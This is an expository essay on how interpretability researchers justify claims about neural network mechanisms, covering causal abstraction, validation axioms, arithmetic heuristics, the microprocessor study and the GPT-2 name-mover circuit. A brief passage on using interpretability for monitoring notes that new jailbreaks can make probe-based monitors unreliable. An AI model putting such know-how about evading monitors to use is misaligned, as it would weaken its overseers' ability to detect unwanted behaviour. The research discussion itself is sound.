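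Whether the two networks run the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Both networks narrow down candidates, but that description does not predict that one of them will do worse on 0 + 2 than on 1 + 1. An algorithmic claim therefore needs to specify which intermediate quantities the network computes.

### Causal abstraction

An interchange intervention on one variable tests one step of a procedure. Causal abstraction extends the test to the whole procedure by requiring that interventions on the network and on the procedure always have matching results.

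Both the network and the procedure are treated as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Let L be the network and H the procedure. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the procedure, and a map ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. H is a causal abstraction of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the procedure. Both routes must end in the same state.

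Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology. A participant sees two shapes and two faces, and judges whether the two pairs have the same relation (both match or both differ). The natural procedure computes two intermediate variables, B₁ (whether the shapes match) and B₂ (whether the faces match), and outputs yes if they are equal.

In a small hand-built network, the inputs x₁ and x₂ stand for the shapes. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. Their activations are equal only when the shapes match, so τ can compute B₁ from them. Suppose the shapes match and the faces differ, so the answer is no. If a researcher replaces these two activations with those from an input with different shapes, B₁ changes to "different" and now agrees with B₂, so the network should answer yes. A full test also swaps B₂ alone, and then both variables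 at once, each from a separate input. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the procedure.

An algorithm's variables rarely correspond so neatly to neurons in a trained network. In earlier work on this task, Atticus Geiger and others found no set of neurons in a trained network that corresponded to B₁, but the two-step procedure fitted after they rotated the activation space of a layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation that redescribes the network's state in new variables without losing information. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system under some permitted translation, so what counts as implementation depends on which translations a researcher permits.

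### Content that depends on the procedure

This account of implementation also affects representational claims. Geiger and colleagues suggest that B₂ means "the faces match" because of its role in the procedure, and that whatever plays the same role in the network therefore has the same meaning.

They test this idea on a circuit that computes whether the shapes match and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of it compares only the faces. But those two values together determine whether the faces match, so the circuit can be translated into the two-step procedure. Changing B₁ on its own in this circuit means replacing the rule that computes the final answer, which is much more drastic than changing an activation. Whether the circuit represents that the faces match depends on whether such operations are acceptable.

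Mistakes raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a network follows the two-step procedure except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. Under that procedure, the network misrepresents those faces. But a more complicated procedure that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, and under it the network makes no mistake. To call this an error, a researcher has to prefer the simpler procedure, even though it fits less well. The six-level scheme ranks algorithmic claims above representational ones, but in cases like these a researcher may need to choose an algorithm before deciding what the activations represent.

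### Can any network implement any procedure?

Philosophers have long worried that the idea of implementing a computation is empty. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of distinct states, which someone could label as the states of a program that adds two numbers. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must break the object into parts whose causal relations match the program's, including what would have happened with other inputs, and causal abstraction makes this requirement precise.

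Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the requirement is not strict enough. They study alignment maps, which redescribe each layer's activations before a swap, and prove that if these maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. This holds for the kinds of swap that researchers use in practice, under some further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input and be able to lead to any output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

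A complicated map can succeed by itself doing the computation attributed to the network. If the activations identify the input, the map can look up the value the algorithm would have computed for that input and assign it to the variable. After a swap, the map can set the activations to whatever makes the network give the expected answer.

Such maps could also be learned. The researchers tested whether Pythia models carry out the name task with an algorithm that has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but accuracy with an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to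 perfect only at the end of training, and their accuracy followed the model's performance more closely.

On the task of comparing two pairs, the intermediate variables seemed much harder to find in the network's third layer than in earlier ones when linear maps were used. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. Some apparent discoveries about a variable's location may therefore depend on the type of map.

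Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma, because researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that are encoded nonlinearly, while those who allow any map can confirm almost any hypothesis. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed the same problem for probes. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because of their results, but say they cannot justify this formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

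Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. In their view, even a strange translation gives a researcher real control over the network, so the implementation claim is true, but it may not explain much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, a child who has learned the two-step procedure for shapes and faces should also manage shapes and arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

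Sutter and colleagues' experiments give this reply some support. Their nonlinear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names had not appeared in the training data. Holding back sentences at random is therefore not enough, and high interchange accuracy means little until researchers test the map on inputs that differ in kind from those used to find it. The reply still does not establish which maps are acceptable, and Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to vary with the system and the task.

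### Checking every step

Interchange intervention accuracy has another limitation, which is that it compares only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that also compare intermediate states. They split the network and the procedure into the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations after a step into the procedure's symbols, such as "the clause is true", and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. Four of their axioms can be checked statistically:

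| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state after each step, and the state the procedure reaches on its own from the input |
| Component equivalence | The network's translated state after each step, and what the procedure's step produces from the network's previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the procedure carries out all the steps up to that point |
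| Component replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the procedure carries out only that step |

Each agreement must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over a stated distribution of inputs. For example, prefix equivalence requires, at every step i,

Pr[α_i(network's state after step i) = procedure's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε

The prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of five steps agrees with the network on 95% of inputs, and each fails on different inputs, the whole procedure may match the network on only 75%. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues' evidence on modular addition resembles the two component axioms, but they did not test the prefix axioms. Palumbo and colleagues ran the tests and report that the account satisfies all four axioms.

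They also applied the axioms to a new case, a small transformer they trained to determine whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause joins two conditions with "or", as in "x is true or y is false". The first half of the network turns the text into a list of clauses, and the second half checks the clauses against different assignments of true and false. This method is practical because five variables have only 32 assignments, although faster methods exist for larger problems.

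A procedure that gives the right answers through the wrong intermediate states would violate these axioms. But the axioms don't limit how complicated α and γ may be, so Sutter and colleagues' problem could recur in those functions. Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and leave open how to judge whether a person can understand the resulting procedure.

### Arithmetic without a short procedure

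A network may also do a task fairly well without any compact procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final token, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers were enough to answer correctly.

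Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often seem to supply information to later layers. Each rule contributes a little, and the right answer gets the highest logit because it satisfies more rules than any other number. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers from 140 to 165, and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer, fits all three rules.

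Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as following heuristics of this kind. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted, so the match is often loose. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table of sums. They consider the wave-like features that an earlier study found in models trained further on addition to be part of a more complex mechanism.

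The modular addition network and the language model both add up many weak contributions to the answer. In modular addition, one formula with five frequencies generates nearly all of these contributions for every pair of numbers, whereas the language model's rules have no such formula. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, so even a complete list of the rules for addition would leave much of subtraction unexplained.

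A programmer could still write out the rules and run them, which meets part of the definition of an algorithmic claim. The definition also requires an ordered series of steps, but the heuristics mostly act in parallel. Most of the evidence therefore supports functional claims about single neurons and the finding that their combined output usually favours the right answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and accept that some models may instead rely on memorised answers or faulty heuristics. Arithmetic in Llama3-8B is an awkward case for the conjecture, because a person can understand each rule but would struggle to keep thousands of them in mind. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*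 (2026) points out that, under a formal definition based on causal abstraction, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. The more rules a researcher has to list to match the network, the closer the explanation comes to copying the circuit.

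## Raising a claim from one level to another

Ablating certain heads in GPT-2 Small weakens its preference for "Mary", and a researcher may want to conclude that the network discards the repeated name. That would raise a topographic claim to an algorithmic one, and the additional evidence it needs is called bridging evidence. Mechanistic Validity ranks the levels and lists the bridging evidence for each step up. Its ranking is

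computational > algorithmic > representational > functional > connectomic > topographic

where ">" means that a claim "makes strictly more commitments about the target system". The last column of the table draws on the site's descriptions of the individual levels.

| Step up | Bridging evidence | When the claim has to come down again |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic to connectomic | Experiments on single routes show that one component affects another | Every route out of the sender has a similar effect |
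| Connectomic to functional | A rule for each component predicts its output on new inputs | The researcher knows only that ablating the component has an effect |
| Functional to representational | The component encodes a specific variable | Interchange interventions do no better than the baseline |
| Representational to algorithmic | The steps have a known order, pass results to each other and together produce the behaviour | Information does not flow as claimed, or the steps are not sufficient |
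| Algorithmic to computational | There is a reason why this is the right problem to solve, and errors fall where the problem is unclear | The reason is missing, or errors have nothing to do with the problem |

A topographic claim is already at the lowest level, so if the evidence goes against it, it fails instead of moving down a level. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, a claim fails when a prediction is wrong, when the effect disappears under a better method, or when what it names turns out not to be a single coherent thing.

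The last step up requires studying the text a network learned from as well as the network itself. *Computational Mode* uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a later year. A later year is right because English writers put the earlier year first in such phrases, and knowing how the network picks the year does not explain this. A researcher would also have to show that the network's mistakes fall mainly where the right answer is unclear. If it failed on one century even though the right answers were clear, the claim would drop back to the algorithmic level.

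More evidence can strengthen a claim without raising it to another level. Ablating head 9.9 on a million more sentences would make the topographic claim more certain, but it would still be topographic. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Pick a Mode Tag* therefore rates the strength of the evidence separately from the level. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* advises researchers to write up a result at the lowest level it supports and to raise it only when the evidence explicitly allows.

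### Whether a lower-level finding is evidence at all

The table rests on what the site calls the independence principle. It holds that evidence at one level is not evidence at a higher level unless bridging evidence accompanies it, and that this follows from the logic of the claims. The argument behind it has three steps:

1. A finding supports a claim only if it tells against that claim's rivals.
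2. A finding at a lower level usually fits several rival claims at a higher level.
3. Therefore, a researcher needs more evidence before accepting any one of them.

Step 1 is too strong if it refers to all of a claim's rivals, because hardly any experiment rules out every alternative. If it refers to only some, many lower-level findings do support higher-level claims. Suppose a researcher considers three accounts of head 9.9 equally likely, then finds that ablating the head shrinks the logit difference. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

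| Account of head 9.9 | Probability before | Chance of this finding if the account is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It promotes "Mary" | 33% | 90% | 47% |
| It suppresses "John" | 33% | 90% | 47% |
| It plays no part | 33% | 10% | 5% |

The finding is evidence for the functional claim "it promotes Mary" because it makes that claim more likely. But it does not distinguish that claim from "it suppresses John", and repeating the ablation any number of times would not do so either.

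The result also depends on which accounts the researcher considered. Mace (2025) finds this problem in experiments on brain circuits, where neuroscientists often lack both precise control over what they alter and a good way to narrow down the candidate functions. An experiment can then seem to confirm a function only because nobody considered the alternatives.

Step 2 has good support. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that for any phenomenon, an enormous range of models meets the basic conditions that philosophers set for a mechanistic explanation. But the number of accounts that remain depends on how much the lower-level finding reveals. For example, a transformer with one layer of attention heads cannot run the two-step procedure of an induction head, so a fact about wiring alone rules out an algorithm. According to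 the site itself, findings about components sometimes justify algorithmic language, if "the implementation is sufficiently constrained". This exception is reasonable, but it contradicts the principle as stated.

The extreme case is having a complete set of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that researchers know every weight, can measure every activation exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the network. Anyone with the weights can calculate the result of any ablation or swap, so if two accounts predict different results for an experiment on the network, the weights already determine which is wrong. The gap between levels is therefore a gap in what researchers have worked out, and bridging evidence adds no fact about the network's workings that the weights leave open. Nanda and colleagues had all the weights of their modular addition network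 from the start, but still had to discover that it placed numbers on circles.

Some claims at the six levels and the computational level depend on more than the network's weights. How often a head attends to "Mary" also depends on the text. A computational claim also depends on the environment, which Bechtel and Shagrir treat as part of what the computational level describes. On Shea's account, what an activation represents depends partly on how training shaped the network.

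The independence principle is good practical advice for judging the evidence in a typical paper, but it is not logically necessary. A lower-level finding supports a higher-level claim to the extent that it rules out competing explanations, and a single ablation rules out few of them.

### Problems with the ranking

At several of the levels, a claim does not include all the ones below it, although the phrase "strictly more commitments" suggests that it does.

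A researcher can learn a head's function without knowing how it connects to other heads. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* multiplies a head's copying matrices by the model's token vectors and output matrix, without using any other head. The result is a table of how strongly the head promotes each token when it attends to any other. If "Paris" is near the top of the row for "France", and enough other countries' rows have their own capitals near the top, the head maps countries to capitals.

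To check this, the researchers removed the heads that scored highest for countries and capitals. Accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to 0%, but only to 95% when they removed random heads instead, and accuracy on other tasks barely changed. The method needed no connectomic evidence, but it covers only what a head writes, which is half of a functional claim, and it predicts this less well when context matters. For giving a word's last letter, the correlation between the scores and what heads in Llama-3.1 8B actually wrote fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt.

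Representational claims do not imply functional ones either. A probe that reads tense from a layer shows that the layer contains that information, but not what any component does to its input. A computational claim, at the top of the ranking, can rest on behaviour alone, as one did when GPT-4's counting errors followed the frequency of numbers in text.

Statistical claims don't fit in the ranking, because a statistical claim doesn't include a topographic one. For example, a head could give "Mary" 59% of its attention and have no effect on the output. *Implementational Mode* nevertheless puts statistical claims between topographic and functional ones, without ranking them against connectomic claims.

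The site's descriptions of the levels also allow shortcuts. A topographic claim can become functional directly, and a connectomic claim can become algorithmic with the formula "wiring + operations + sufficiency", which skips the representational level. These routes form a branching diagram instead of a ladder, which is closer to how the evidence works. If Geiger and colleagues are right that content can depend on the algorithm, one arrow may run downwards, from the algorithmic level to the representational.

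The rules for raising a claim also differ across the site. In the table above, an algorithmic claim requires ordered steps that are jointly sufficient, and a computational claim requires a reason why the problem is the right one. Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity requires interchange interventions for an algorithmic claim and the same behaviour in other architectures for a computational one. By that standard, finding the name behaviour in five other models would help raise a claim to the computational level, although it gives no reason why any of them should choose "Mary".

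Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V2 — Level–Evidence Match* uses a different set of levels, in which "functional" means only that a model performs a task. Under its rule, a claim falls to the highest level whose requirements it fully meets. In its worked example, the site lowers a causal claim about subject-verb agreement to representational because the claim lacks several tests, including a comparison with a random baseline. But representational claims also require that comparison, so the claim should have fallen further under the site's rule.

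### Starting from a candidate algorithm

A researcher can also work in the other direction, by writing down a possible algorithm and searching the network for its variables. For the name task, the candidates might be "discard the repeated name" and "find the giver from the grammar and name the other person". These give different answers when a sentence also mentions Mary twice, so the researcher can first compare them with the network's answers to such sentences. If the first candidate matches better, some activation should record which name occurs twice, and swapping this record should change the answer.

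This approach directly addresses the problem in step 1, because the researcher chooses experiments for which the candidates predict different results. One risk is that a search with a flexible enough map can find almost any algorithm in almost any network, as Sutter and colleagues proved. Another is that the right algorithm may not be on the list. Li and colleagues searched Othello-GPT for black and white discs, but finding the simpler encoding required a different choice of variable.

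Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, expect that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone guessed it, but that there are too many possible models of the brain to rely on guessing. They studied what happens when researchers collect data without such a guess.

### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

Jonas and Kording analysed the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand it completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using an arithmetic unit and small stores for numbers, called registers, and moves on to the next. An earlier project had photographed the chip and mapped the connections of its 3,510 transistors so accurately that a simulation could run real games. Jonas and Kording simulated the start of Donkey Kong,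 Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the transistors' switching like the firing of neurons.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether three video games still ran. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest stopped only some of the games. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game, but a researcher with only these results might announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor".

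Other methods also gave misleading results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions had rhythms like those of a brain, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. The researchers also inferred connections between regions by testing whether past activity in one helped predict activity in another. This correctly showed that registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

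| Level | What they had | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic | The transistors that each game needs | That none of them is specific to a game |
| Connectomic | Every connection, and some groups of similarly wired transistors | How the wiring forms a hierarchy of working units |
| Statistical | Tuning to brightness, regional rhythms | Whether these patterns matter to the computation |
| Functional | The rule for a single transistor, known in advance | What larger units such as adders do |
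| Representational | Patterns of activity that follow the clock and the read-write signal | How the chip uses these signals |
| Algorithmic | Nothing | The cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions |

The study also shows a weakness in the formula "wiring + operations + sufficiency". The simulation meets all three conditions because it has the full wiring, the rule for every transistor and the right behaviour. But its steps are transistors switching, so it doesn't help a reader arrive at the idea of an instruction. A claim can therefore reach the algorithmic level and still explain little because its components are too small.

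The result doesn't show that these methods must fail. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one operation, such as addition, instead of starting a game. Interpretability researchers can isolate one operation more easily, and they try to do so with matched prompts that differ in one name. They can also swap activations between inputs, which Jonas and Kording did not try.

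### A cycle instead of a ladder

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for getting from observations to mechanisms. A further principle, which they number zero, applies throughout: the result depends partly on how researchers measure it. The five are:

1. Treat the choice of components as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
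4. Distinguish what the components do from how they work together.
5. Find out what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice of components.

The principles about use, role and organisation cover much the same gaps as the site's table. The main difference is that researchers can address the principles in any order and return to them. Work on the fifth principle can lead a researcher back to the first. For example, separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder may yield different features that together span the same subspace, in which case the subspace is the better unit to study. Returning to the first principle would also have helped with the microprocessor.

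An example from neuroscience shows why the effect of disabling a component does not reveal the component's role. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird soon sings normally again. Suddenly silencing the region also disturbs other circuits that the song depends on, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own role.

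A 2016 study of mice by Nuo Li and colleagues provides an example of bridging evidence about organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity on both sides of one part of its brain predicts what the movement will be. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might be redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

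Hu and colleagues do not say how much evidence each principle requires or when the cycle should stop, so two teams could follow all five principles and still disagree about whether a claim is ready to be raised.

### What papers disclose about their evidence

*Position*, the May 2026 audit by Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, examines whether papers justify their causal claims by looking for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from a result. For instance, concluding from a patching experiment that a network relies on a certain direction assumes that the patch did not activate a normally dormant pathway.

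None of the ten papers in the main audit had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. None fully carried out the test the audit required of whether its causal claim could be false, although three did part of it. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so with caveats. The other two, both mainly about how such methods fail, kept the score and the assumptions separate.

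In a larger audit, two people rated each of 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how the audit resolved the raters' disagreements. The stricter rule counted all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching, where researchers have written more about misleading results. The raters' agreement on this question was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

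The larger audit also reports that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions, and presents this as its most secure result. But the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found such a section. The evidence for this point comes from the ten papers, a non-random sample rated by one person. The audit also measures whether papers state their assumptions, not whether they claim too high a level. A paper could list every assumption behind an ablation and still call the result an algorithm. The counts make overclaiming plausible, but nobody has measured how common it is.

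### Which level is enough for which use

A higher-level claim is not always worth the effort of establishing it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* separates three questions about a model that refuses harmful requests: whether a layer's activations predict refusal, whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, and what change would have made it refuse a particular prompt on which it wrongly complied. Evidence that answers one question does not answer the next. These distinctions apply across the six levels and matter as much as the levels do in practice.

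| Use | What is usually enough | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A statistical claim, or a representational claim based on a probe | Accuracy on the kind of text the monitor will see |
| Editing | An intervention that has the desired effect | The target behaviour and others that should not change |
| Predicting new behaviour | A functional claim about the parts involved, or an algorithmic claim | Predictions about inputs of a new kind |
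| Assurance | A complete algorithmic account, or a check of every case | The whole range of inputs the assurance covers |

A monitor can use information that the model ignores, as long as that information reliably accompanies the behaviour. New jailbreaks can make it unreliable. Editing a model requires causal evidence, but not knowledge of the algorithm the model uses. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* requires an edit to remove the unwanted behaviour across a stated range of inputs without doing damage elsewhere in that range. Hase and colleagues found, when editing facts in language models, that a map of which components matter is a poor substitute for trying the edit.

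Higher levels are most useful for prediction. A researcher who knows that a network uses the Pizza procedure can work out that, if it has only one circle, it will do worse on 0 + 2 than on 1 + 1. The researcher could not predict this from a list of the network's important neurons.

Assurance is the most demanding use, because one exception can defeat it. For modular addition with P = 113, a developer could run all 12,769 sums and would need no explanation. Language models accept far too many inputs to test them all, so an explanation would have to cover the untested cases. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* downgrades even a fully validated claim if someone finds a component the claim doesn't account for or if one of its predictions fails. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for caution about current findings with two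 peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. Only a third study showed that each was partly right, so a hospital relying on either of the first two would have had no way to know that its conclusion was incomplete.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers should try to build such explanations from the bottom up. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following molecules. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce a model's behaviour to a paragraph when its weights can take up terabytes. If someone could, the model could probably have been much smaller. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also say the field has a poor record. In one study, researchers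 spent months finding the components behind a single task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

They recommend starting from representations spread over many neurons, and using them to detect and control traits such as honesty. This is still a claim about a network's interior, but it is made at the representational level and supported by interventions, so it suits monitoring and editing well. Their argument about size is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behaviour. The procedure for modular addition fits in a few lines, although arithmetic in Llama3-8B seems to need thousands of rules. Their argument about unusual cases also applies to their own proposal. A direction that makes a model more honest on the tested prompts may fail on unusual ones, and without a higher-level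 account, a developer has little basis for predicting which prompts it will fail on.

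## One circuit examined at every level

Wang and colleagues reported evidence at all six levels for their account of how GPT-2 Small chooses "Mary", and other researchers have since rechecked much of it. The proposed procedure is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Proposed job in the example sentence |
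|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read that record and steer the name-movers away from "John" |
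| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate if the name-movers fail |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. Each head belongs to the circuit at only one position in the sentence, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

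### Which heads matter

The strongest topographic claim is that these heads are enough to produce most of the preference for the right name, on sentences from the fifteen templates and with the MLP layers left running. When the researchers ablated the other heads, 87% of the logit difference remained. Necessity is harder to show, because self-repair hid most of the damage when they ablated the three name-movers. The evidence is clearer for the four S-inhibition heads. Ablating all of them along with everything outside the circuit reduced the logit difference to 0.24.

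The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, although it depends on them. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together brought the logit difference to −1.1, so the model gave "John" the higher logit.

The circuit may also leave out heads. To check, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should have similar effects if nothing outside the circuit matters. The effects were similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart. Heads outside the circuit can therefore affect the output a great deal once certain heads inside it are removed.

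A circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the negative name-movers and three others, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. The 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, probably in part because it includes two heads that work against the right answer. The smaller circuit did much worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, so it is less complete despite its better faithfulness score.

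### What the 87% measures

The 87% also depends on how the researchers ablated the rest of the network. They replaced its activations with averages over three-name sentences from the same template. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reran the test with small changes. Using values from single sentences instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ignoring the positions at which each head belongs to the circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it. Some combinations of these changes gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

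The version that best matches the hypothesis ablates connections and distinguishes between positions, because the circuit specifies both. Its median score was well above 100%. This means the circuit alone gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, so something outside the circuit must normally reduce that advantage.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gives 4.5 / 5, or 90%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real sentences. Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.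 The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

The type of ablation also determines which task the circuit is tested on, and either choice is reasonable. Ablating with averages keeps the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. If the researchers had used zeros, the circuit would also have needed the components that predict a name at all.

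Other measurements of the same circuit give different figures. An appendix to the original paper lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would be 74%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured faithfulness relative to a fully ablated baseline and got 96% with averages and 64% with values from single sentences. "Most of the preference" is a fair summary for averages, but the exact percentage depends as much on the test as on the 26 heads.

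### How the heads connect

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. They found that the S-inhibition heads affect the name-movers' queries, and that duplicate-token and induction heads affect the values the S-inhibition heads copy. The strongest connectomic claim is that information about the repeated name follows this route. In a related test, they replaced the early heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This reduced the logit difference, with at least 88% of the effect of making the same replacement in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

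Wang and colleagues patched the link from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads, although Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* says they only inferred it from layer order. The gap in their evidence is that they found the connections one step at a time but tested the finished circuit by ablating heads. Their list of connections is probably also incomplete. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced what drives each head's attention in individual sentences. For GPT-2 Small, it found an average of 154 connections among 85 nodes, where a node is one component at one token.

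### What the activity looks like

The main statistical finding is that, across sentences from the templates, an average of 59% of the name-movers' attention goes to the indirect object. For the S-inhibition heads, 51% goes to the second mention of the subject. Some of the early heads' attention patterns also hold on repeated sequences of random tokens, where heads 0.1 and 3.0 are among the three that attend most to an earlier copy of the current token.

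These averages may hide differences between sentences made from the same template. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 Small 300 similar prompts in which someone gave one of eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

They counted a prompt as correct only if the next word the model wrote was the right name, so their overall accuracy of 79.7% doesn't contradict the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names. A model that followed "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail the first test but could still pass the second by giving the right name the higher logit.

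The study also shows that a strong correlation does not establish a cause. One sparse autoencoder feature, labeled as being about cryptographic keys, had an average activation of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Removing it from the 45 prompts lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature did not cause the failures. When the researchers generated the prompts with five different random seeds, prompts with "the keys" always had a high failure rate, but this feature was the strongest correlate in only one run.

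### What each head writes

The best-supported functional claim is that the three name-movers raise the logit of the name they attend to. The evidence is their copy scores, which are above 95%. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative name-movers' output, those heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The negative name-movers therefore lower the logit of the name they attend to, which fits the later account of head 10.7 as a copy-suppression head.

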